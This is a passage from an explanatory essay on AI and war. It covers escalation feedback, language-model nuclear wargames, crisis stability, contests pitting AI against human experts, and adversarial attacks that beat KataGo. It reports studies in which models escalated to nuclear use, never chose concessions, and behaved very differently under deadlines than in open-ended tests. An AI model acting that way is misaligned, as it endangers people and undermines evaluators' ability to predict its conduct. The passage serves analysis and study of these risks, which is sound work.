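| 1.05 | 95 | 7 minutes 55 seconds | 15 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 or less | Never | – | – |

Both sides' behaviour determines *g*. If each side answers every blow with one about 22 per cent heavier, *g* is 1.5. Neither side has to want escalation, because a navy that tries to match the last blow but overestimates it by 22 per cent has the same effect. One side can stop the growth alone. If it replies with four fifths of the force it received while the other side keeps adding 22 per cent, *g* falls to 0.98 and the fighting slowly dies down, but the restrained side takes more damage than it inflicts.

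A pause only delays escalation unless someone uses it to lower *g*. Suppose both navies' weapons stop automatically once the force has grown tenfold, which happens at the sixth exchange, after 30 seconds. If they resume with the same settings, they reach the hundredfold level after another 30 seconds. If officers first change the settings so that *g* is 0.8, the force drops below its starting level within 11 exchanges.

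The model leaves out distance and ammunition, both of which slow a real war. A missile flying at 700 metres per second needs about 24 minutes to cover 1,000 km, however quickly software launches it. Five-second exchanges are therefore possible only between forces already close together, or in computer networks. Ammunition also runs out. If the first volley is ten missiles and each volley is 50% larger than the last, the first 13 volleys use almost 3,900 missiles, which is more than most navies could fire. A flash war is more plausible in a crowded strait than between continents, and it would probably be short.

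### The comparison with markets

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. A joint report by the two federal market regulators that September began its account with a single large order. A mutual fund company was selling 75,000 futures contracts on an index of 500 large companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and sold them on to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

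At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The halt helped end the crash, but many individual shares kept falling for some minutes more.

The crash resembles a flash war in that separate programs, each following a reasonable rule, produced a result none of their owners wanted. It also shows how a very short pause can lower *g*, because traders and programs had time to withdraw some orders and place others.

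The comparison does not extend to how the market recovered. Every order for those contracts passed through the exchange's own computers, so the exchange could stop all the traders at once without asking them. No trader lost out by stopping, because the others had stopped too. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but no one can undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading, and no way to call a timeout.

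A government could program its own weapons to halt automatically, but it might lose its drones if they stopped for five seconds and the enemy's did not. The winning side would also have the least reason to accept a pause. Leaders can negotiate one over hotlines between capitals, but a conversation takes minutes. Buyers also stabilise a falling market once prices are low enough, and war has no equivalent.

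### Wargames about machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. These findings are connected because a government that switches its drones to automatic as a warning also gives up some of its ability to stop them.

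RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. In the strait, a captain might turn his ship away to calm the situation, but the other navy's software could classify the turn as a manoeuvre to get a better shot. RAND describes its report as exploratory, and a single wargame cannot show how often this kind of escalation would occur.

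### Games played by language models

More recent studies replace the human players with language models. These games test advice and planning rather than weapons, but they show how software responds to an opponent's moves. In an early example from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, all now obsolete, run invented nations through a simulated 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. A brief by the team for Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports that all five models showed some escalation, that its pattern was hard to predict, and that some games ended in nuclear use. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer.

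*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne of King's College London, describes a more elaborate experiment. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an all-out attack rather than the limited use of tactical weapons on a battlefield.

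Payne ran 21 games, and in 95 per cent of them at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed each of three thresholds, and its wins against the other two models.

| Model | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
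| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high, because Payne counts every action at or above that rung of the ladder, including strategic threats and a final warning. A model that went straight to a threat without using a weapon would therefore be counted as having used one.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which they did in about 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

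How far the games escalated depended heavily on which models were paired. When Claude played itself, both sides escalated quickly and the game ended after seven turns. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the feedback model, the Claude pair had a high *g* and the GPT-5.2 pair had a *g* close to 1.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won most of its games, sometimes after opponents had come to rely on its restraint. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario's story. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended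 games would have badly misjudged how it behaves when it is about to lose.

The game also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning out one to three rungs more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that the extra escalation was unintended. Games averaged about 13 nuclear-level actions, and at 10 per cent per action, that many would give a 75 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games and produced two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other, a larger tactical campaign.

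### Where the escalation comes from

The rules of Payne's game partly explain the escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but strategic nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to act more severely than its opponent. Few real leaders could expect to benefit from a nuclear war in this way.

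*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games that support this explanation. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had language models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They do not know whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or because of the free choice of moves, and they propose running one model a few hundred times to find out.

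Models may also escalate because of their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts learns the exaggeration without the doubts. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since an instruction to win may lead a model to apply whatever it has learned about winning.

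Models escalate much less when they answer a single question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, several variations of 76 crisis scenarios and asked every question five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. The gap between these results and Payne's suggests that repeated play against an opponent accounts for much of the escalation Payne found, although the scenarios and most of the models also differed.

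The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a staff officer who asked the same model the same question twice could easily get different advice. Jensen and colleagues also report that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

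### Comparison with human players

None of these results shows that machines escalate more than people would, because that comparison requires people to play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

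A newer comparison of models with people gave less clear results. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of American graduate students had received in four simulations, three of them about international crises. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students hardly more often than chance.

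Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Severity rose more for some models than for the students, and less for others. The rise is therefore not unique to machines, and part of it may come from how the simulations unfold. The students were not experienced officials, and there were only 45 choices to compare in the second round.

### What a simulated game can show

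A game can show that a chain of events is possible and how particular software behaves under particular rules. It cannot give the probability of a real war, because there is no record of nuclear crises between machines to check it against. Running one model a thousand times measures precisely how that model behaves in that game, but does not remove bias in the model or the game. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between language models provide data about the models, not about human crises. That limitation matters less if governments start taking advice from such models, because the models' behaviour then becomes part of the crisis.

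Results also vary from one war game to another. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that its author's own AI simulations seldom led to all-out nuclear exchanges. Nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI system played Russia in an Arctic war with NATO, to test whether specialists would find its behaviour realistic. Even if they did, Russia's leaders might act differently in a real war.

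Wargames can change policy by exposing an assumption. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its players. The game helped shift US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

### Why speed can reward the first strike

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons threaten it, because two swarms facing each other at close range would have only seconds to react to an ambiguous event. Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that governments have less reason to wait if they fear losing quickly.

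Whether fear of an attack leads a government to strike first depends on how likely it thinks the attack is and how much being struck first would hurt it. Suppose it values a crisis that ends peacefully at 100, a war in which it strikes first at 70 and a war in which the enemy strikes first at 20. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is worth 100 − 80*q* on average, so striking first looks better once *q* exceeds 37.5 per cent. If the government spreads out its drones and keeps some in reserve, being struck first might be worth 60 instead of 20. It would then strike first only if *q* exceeded 75 per cent.

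Fast autonomous weapons can reduce stability through both parts of this calculation. They make a surprise attack more damaging if they can destroy the enemy's forces before those forces respond. They can also raise *q*, because a navy that switches its drones to automatic for protection looks much like one preparing to attack, and the other side has little time to tell the difference.

Forces that can survive an attack and strike back reduce the danger. For nuclear powers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the effect of AI depends on these forces. Submarines that an enemy cannot find give a government time to wait, however fast the fighting on the surface is. If AI helped the enemy find them, the government would have less time.

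### Nuclear warning

Nuclear forces have long faced this problem with human crews. Governments want their weapons always to work after an authorised order and never to work without one, but measures that serve one aim can hinder the other. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to launch on warning, firing them after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Its leaders would have only minutes to judge whether the report was true.

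In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. He also thought that the United States would launch far more than five missiles in a real attack. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. He later put the chance of a real attack at about even, but he correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

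Petrov used knowledge from outside the warning system. Brookings' *How Unchecked AI Could Trigger a Nuclear War* notes that the prevailing doctrine called for immediate retaliation, and says it is unclear whether an AI system would have reached his conclusion. A program that only converted satellite detections into a recommendation would have failed. But engineers could give a better program the same three facts that Petrov used, and a modern language model might be able to discuss why a five-missile attack makes no sense. It is harder to make a program recognise which outside facts matter in a situation that nobody foresaw.

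The chance that an alarm is real also depends on what else is happening. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In peacetime, if the chance of attack on a given night is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. During a war at sea, when the chance of attack might be one in 100, that rises to about 91 per cent. A flash war with conventional weapons could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if no machine had any control over nuclear weapons, because leaders would believe an alarm that they would otherwise have doubted.

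AI could also make nuclear warning safer. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using it to watch an adversary's forces and check reports faster, giving leaders more time to decide. But they would lose that extra time if they shortened their launch procedures because they trusted the new system.

### The case that machines change little

The main reply to these worries is that human leaders decide whether to start wars. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is ever likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

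In the strait, then, a flash battle need not become a war. After a minute the nearest drones are destroyed or out of ammunition, and the two governments have hours to decide how to respond. They could treat the fighting as a malfunction, as governments have often done with border clashes they did not want to pursue. This is a strong argument against the idea that machines would fight an entire war without people.

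Leaders might still choose to escalate, because they would be deciding after ships had been sunk and sailors killed, and neither side could easily prove to the other that its software had fired by mistake. AI Frontiers lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation among the ways AI may make people more likely to go to war.

Engineers can also program machines to hold fire because, as Arkin argued, a robot does not need to protect itself. A navy might let its drones shoot only at the weapon that attacked them and allow the whole group ten shots before it needs a new order from a person. This cap limits the growth of force whatever the value of *g*. But an enemy who learned of the cap could send an eleventh missile, so ships with crews would probably need a higher limit than drones patrolling alone. Scharre doubts that simple rules can replace an instruction like "use force to defend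 yourself, but don't start a war", which people can follow because they understand its purpose.

Losing a drone may also provoke less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, and said that killing perhaps 150 people would have been disproportionate to losing an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a pilot had died, but one case is not enough to show that drone losses generally provoke less anger.

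Shooting down a drone may be less likely to bring retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft, but players' experience in RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may also deter better than uncrewed ones. Putting people at risk shows that a government is serious. Governments may also send drones where they would never send a pilot. If shooting down a drone is a fifth as likely to bring retaliation, but states fly drones into disputed airspace ten times as often as crewed aircraft and lose them at the same rate, retaliation becomes twice as common. In the strait, drones also fly among crewed ships, and a missile that misses a drone can hit a ship.

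## What it means to fight an opponent that outthinks humans

The drones in the strait were fast but not clever. Suppose instead that one of the two states has software that reliably chooses better actions than the people opposing it, making that state a smarter adversary. The state's leaders still set the software's goals and can switch it off, so this case differs from one in which an AI system is outside anyone's command. Officers on the other side may not understand the plans they face, even when they have time to study them.

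Nobody has fought a war against an opponent smarter than humans. The nearest evidence comes from contests between machines and human experts in dogfighting, drone racing, chess and Go, and from simple mathematics about the number and quality of forces. Machines have won by wide margins at tasks with clear rules, but they have sometimes lost when given a modest handicap or faced with an odd strategy.

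### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

A novice playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could predict those moves, he could play them himself and would be just as strong. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names this situation after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence. An editor rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

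The essay's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose an observer who can't predict Deep Blue's next move gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance. A second, imaginary player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same chances. The observer's forecast is the same for both players, but he should expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, there is probably a good reason for it that he missed.

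Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 points gives 99 per cent. The formula contains nothing about moves.

The essay notes that the idea can fail in a simple, closed setting, where people may already know the best play. No computer can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. Some military problems are almost as simple. Suppose an attacker must take one of two roads, and the defender has one reserve, which stops the attack if it is on the same road. If the defender places the reserve by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever it is. But the defender loses this protection if the attacker finds a third road.

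### Planning, deception and deterrence

Military staffs usually plan around what they think the enemy is most likely to do. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent along the northern road, 25 per cent along the coast and 5 per cent over the mountains, and send nearly everyone north and to the coast. A smarter enemy can work out the same forecast, and the mountains then become attractive because few troops are guarding them. Against such an opponent, it makes sense to put more resources into measures that are useful whatever the enemy does, such as reserves, dispersed supplies and routes for retreat, even if this weakens the defence against the likeliest attack.

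Deception still works against a smarter opponent that lacks information. The opponent cannot work out by reasoning alone that a tank is a dummy if every sensor reading matches a real one. But a deceiver has to guess what the opponent will conclude from the evidence, which is harder when the opponent reasons better than the deceiver.

Human officers would also find it harder to exploit the enemy's apparent mistakes. Suppose an ordinary enemy leaves a flank exposed ten times, nine by mistake and once as a trap. A smarter enemy might make a fifth as many mistakes and set three times as many traps, which gives 1.8 mistakes and 3 traps. An exposed flank would then be a trap about 62 per cent of the time. Officers who knew this would hesitate and miss some real opportunities.

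Deterrence may survive better, because it does not require predicting the enemy's moves. If an attacker values an island at 10 and would lose 100 from successful retaliation, seizing the island is worthwhile only if the attacker's software can find a plan that prevents retaliation more than nine times in ten. That is much harder than finding a plan that usually wins the battle. A smarter adversary weakens mild threats more than severe ones, because if the attacker would lose only 20, a plan that prevented retaliation just over half the time would be enough.

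A defender cannot know whether the enemy has found such a plan, and the enemy may be unable to prove it has without revealing the plan. States have no equivalent of the ratings that chess players can compare before a game, so two governments may disagree about whose software is better, and each may go to war expecting to win.

### Dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winner, Falco, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat a US Air Force instructor 5–0. The instructor, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the fights as one-on-one, with neither aircraft starting at an advantage. The last fight was the only one in which Banger survived the first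 few passes.

The conditions matter a great deal, and Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes most of them:

- **Information:** Falco received the exact position and motion of both aircraft. The organisers tried to give Banger matching information through a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read it from a display.
- **Weapons:** Neither side fired a real gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping the other inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long.
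- **Safety rules:** In training, pilots must stay 500 feet apart and avoid most head-on shots. The simulation had no such limits, and Banger said that Falco exploited the habits he had formed under them.
- **Physical strain:** Banger felt none of the crushing forces of a tight turn, which would have made a real fight harder for him.
- **Learning:** Falco had trained on at least four billion examples but could not learn during the contest, whereas Banger could.

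Banger used that last advantage in the fifth fight by diving towards the minimum permitted altitude. This was a good idea because earlier versions of Falco had broken the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive fights, but Heron had fixed the fault before the final.

Much of Falco's advantage came from precision. A DARPA commentator credited it with "superhuman aiming ability" but limited his praise to "this specific scenario", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Falco's head-on attacks were a good choice only for a pilot who could aim that well. The trials are therefore stronger evidence of superhuman control than of superhuman tactics.

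The programs have since moved into real aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, but did not say who won. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an AI-piloted F-16, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that ran the 2020 simulation. By July 2026 the defence company Anduril was building autonomous combat aircraft in Ohio (Donaldson, 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). The Air Force's orders show that it wants such aircraft, but not how well they would do against a good pilot.

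### Drone races

Drone racing is better evidence because the aircraft are real and the results are public. Human pilots were far ahead until recently. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) describes a contest in which a professional pilot flew a course in 6 seconds and the best autonomous drone took 11.

Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022, and the results were published in *Nature* in 2023. It flew on its own sensors, but its developers had used motion capture, which tracks objects precisely with cameras around the room, to correct for errors in those sensors. Motion capture seems to matter. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena that had it, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena that didn't.

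In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that it used one camera and motion sensors, and that the organisers banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. The drones flew two laps through 11 gates. The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a row, with a best time of 16.56 seconds. The fastest human time in the published knockout results was 19.14 seconds.

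DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, is partly right to present the drone's win as a break from contests held in conditions that favoured the machines. But the drone still had a map of the gates and relied on their square shape, whereas people can fly through gates of other shapes without retraining. Crashes also decided much of the tournament. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three humans in their heats against the drone, or for the drone in the final. Delft's most reliable program completed about 88 per cent of its 43 flights, but it was about seven seconds slower than its fastest.

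At the next championship, in January 2026, however, the South Korean champion Minchan Kim beat an AI drone by five heats to four. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, explains that Kim often let the drone lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. This account comes from the institute behind the losing team, and the institute has no obvious reason to flatter Kim. The same team had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

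Kim planned around his opponent's weakness, which is close to what outthinking someone means. These drones had more trouble sharing the air with other aircraft than flying fast. The 2025 Delft drone could not detect other drones. This did no harm when it raced one human at a time, but in a race among four AI drones it flew into another team's aircraft and came third. In a similar race in 2026, only one of the four drones finished cleanly.

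### A simulated network attack

Computer networks suit AI better, since software can act in them directly. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

These rates measure skill at a long and difficult task. The simulated network had no defenders who noticed the attack and responded, so the rates do not measure how well the model would cope if a real defender disconnected machines or changed passwords halfway through.

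### How much a head start is worth

Chess allows a cleaner test of how far resources make up for skill, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo with a different handicap in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves at the start. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 David Smerdon, a weaker grandmaster, beat Komodo 5–1 in a match where the engine started without a knight.

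By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns and all of a side's pieces other than the king are worth 39. Removing about 8 per cent of the engine's forces was enough to turn a hopeless match into an easy one for its opponent. Material is only a rough measure of strength, but the result shows that a fairly small advantage in resources can offset a very large advantage in skill.

Later engines have complicated this conclusion. Komodo chose its moves as if its opponent would reply nearly perfectly, which is a poor assumption for a player who is behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, trained versions of it to play with fewer pieces than the opponent. These versions keep the position complicated and avoid even trades, and in fast games they have beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight. The handicap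 people need therefore depends on how well the machine exploits human error and how long the people have to think.

### Numbers against quality

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of how numbers and quality trade off in battle during the First World War. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at the enemy throughout, then

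d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle. If it is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. For 100 units to match 300, *a* × 100² must equal *b* × 300², so each of the 100 must be nine times as good as each of the 300. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it receives over more units.

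If the 100 units are only four times as good, they lose, and about 224 of the 300 survive. If the units are equally good, about 283 of the 300 survive.

In this model, quality means only how fast a unit destroys enemy units, which better aim would improve. Better decisions can also change how many units fight at once. The table shows the quality that 100 units would need if they could fight the 300 in separate groups, one at a time.

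| How the 300 are divided | Quality the 100 need to match them |
|---|---|
| One group of 300 | 9 times |
| Two groups of 150 | 4.5 times |
| Three groups of 100 | 3 times |
| Ten groups of 30 | 0.9 times |

In the last case, the smaller force would win even with slightly worse weapons. This is the strongest mathematical reason to think that a smarter commander could defeat a much larger force. But the 300 will try to stay together, and the model lets the 100 move freely between fights. A larger force that refuses to divide can deny its opponent this advantage, if it can leave some places undefended.

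The square law fails when gunners fire into an area without seeing individual targets, because a larger force then also gives the enemy more to hit. Strength rises in proportion to numbers instead of their square, so the 100 need only three times the quality to match the 300. The law also fails for one-way attack drones, because a drone that destroys itself cannot fire again. If 300 drones each have a 30 per cent chance of hitting, they score 90 hits on average. To match that, 100 drones need a 90 per cent chance, which is again three times the quality. If the 300 improve to 40 per cent, they average 120 hits, which is more than the 100 could score even if every drone hit.

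The model also leaves out retreat, reinforcements, terrain and morale. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law closely to the battle of Iwo Jima, but later studies of daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes found a poor fit. The model is useful for showing why superior numbers are hard to overcome, but it is unreliable for forecasting a particular battle.

### Beating programs that beat everyone

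Go programs have been stronger than any human since soon after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues nevertheless beat KataGo, one of the strongest, by training a second program solely to exploit its weaknesses. The second program learned by playing KataGo repeatedly and keeping what worked. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above human level.

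Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to fix the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. One attacker won 91 per cent of its games against a version that KataGo's developers had trained to resist the trick.

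A program can therefore beat every normal opponent and still lose to someone who searches for its blind spots. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) had warned of this danger for military AI, arguing that an enemy could study a widely available model in private to find inputs that mislead it, and that relying on one best model creates a single point of failure. The attack on KataGo supports the second warning as well, because it worked against other Go programs without further training.

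Exploiting a hidden weakness would be harder in war. The Go researchers had their own copy of KataGo and could play it as often as they liked, while an army rarely has a copy of the enemy's software. It may get one, as Ukrainian experts did when they read the unencrypted code in crashed Russian drones. The enemy can also replace a program once someone exploits it. The weaker side is therefore more likely to win a battle or two this way than the war, unless the enemy cannot work out why it is losing.

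### Fog, friction and missing data

Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole board, soldiers fight with incomplete information. The theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote about this uncertainty, now called the fog of war, and about friction, the many small failures that make simple tasks difficult. Fog alone is not much protection against a machine that has had enough practice. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, where the opponent's cards are hidden, and reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a video game in which players act at the same time and see only part of the map.

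An AI planner cannot get enough practice from real wars. Feldman and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, trained on 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. No state can fight even a hundred real naval battles to train a planner, so it would have to use simulations, but simulations can be inaccurate. The Delft drone's simulator predicted real lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision. A planner trained on simulated wars might likewise learn how fast an attack could go without learning what would make it fail. It might also find a plan that works only because of a mistake in the simulation.

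Chance reduces the value of skill in any one battle. Suppose a side with better software would win 90 per cent of battles on planning alone, but chance decides half of all battles, with even odds. That side then wins 70 per cent of battles overall. The weaker side has a 30 per cent chance of winning a single battle, but over nine battles, the stronger side wins most of them about 90 per cent of the time. Chance therefore protects the weaker side better in a short war than in a long one.

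### When the rules can change

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not knock the board over. In a shared environment, both sides can do the equivalent of knocking the board over. A navy that is losing to better software can jam the software's communications, attack the computers it runs on, bring in an ally or refuse to fight. Banger had none of these options in the dogfight trials because he had to fight one aircraft at a time from a neutral start.

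*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) argues that AI built for a narrow task is fragile because it cannot go beyond its programming if the rules change. *Strong Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Stewart, 2015), a US Naval War College paper, advises commanders to confront enemy AI with ill-structured problems, on the assumption that it thinks faster than people but more linearly. That assumption is less plausible now, because language models can handle loosely defined problems that no program could in 2015. The advice is still sensible against a program trained for one task, but a more general system might adapt, or change the rules itself.

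People disagree about whether intelligence matters more or less outside games. A smarter player has no advantage at noughts and crosses but a huge one at chess, which suggests that the advantage should be larger still in war, where there are far more options. But some things are hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster is. A brilliant meteorologist can predict next year's weather hardly better than anyone else. War involves both kinds of problem. Calculation helps with routing supplies past an enemy's patrols, but it may not help with predicting whether a government will fall after a defeat.

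*Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Robert McNamara, US defence secretary during the Vietnam War, brought in brilliant young analysts, the "Whiz Kids", who reasoned carefully and still contributed to a catastrophe. They had no reliable way to measure their progress. A machine could well reason better than they did, but it would still need a way to learn whether its side was winning, and better reasoning would not by itself make a government legitimate to its own people.

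### Which advantages carry over

Precise control is the advantage most likely to carry over to war, because machines have already shown it in real aircraft with ordinary sensors. It also takes little computing power. The neural network that flew the Delft drone has three layers of 64 neurons and runs on a small flight-control chip. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such fast flight has obvious military uses. Skill at long, well-defined tasks probably carries over too, as the network attack suggests, but this skill is unproven against an active defender.

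The evidence is much weaker for the abilities that would make a state's software a smarter adversary across a whole war, such as choosing which battles to fight, reading an enemy government's intentions and knowing when to stop. A program good at these things would be more dangerous than one that aims well, but a 5–0 score in a simulator is very little evidence of such abilities. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because nobody can run the decisive test in peacetime.

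Once a program flies well, a state can install it in every aircraft that can run it. An air force needs years to train a pilot like Banger and cannot copy him, so it has usually had to choose between a few excellent units and many ordinary ones. In Lanchester's terms, software could give the side with 300 units the better ones too. But copies of one program tend to fail together, so an opponent who found a weakness like KataGo's could exploit it in all 300.

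## When the AI system itself is the adversary

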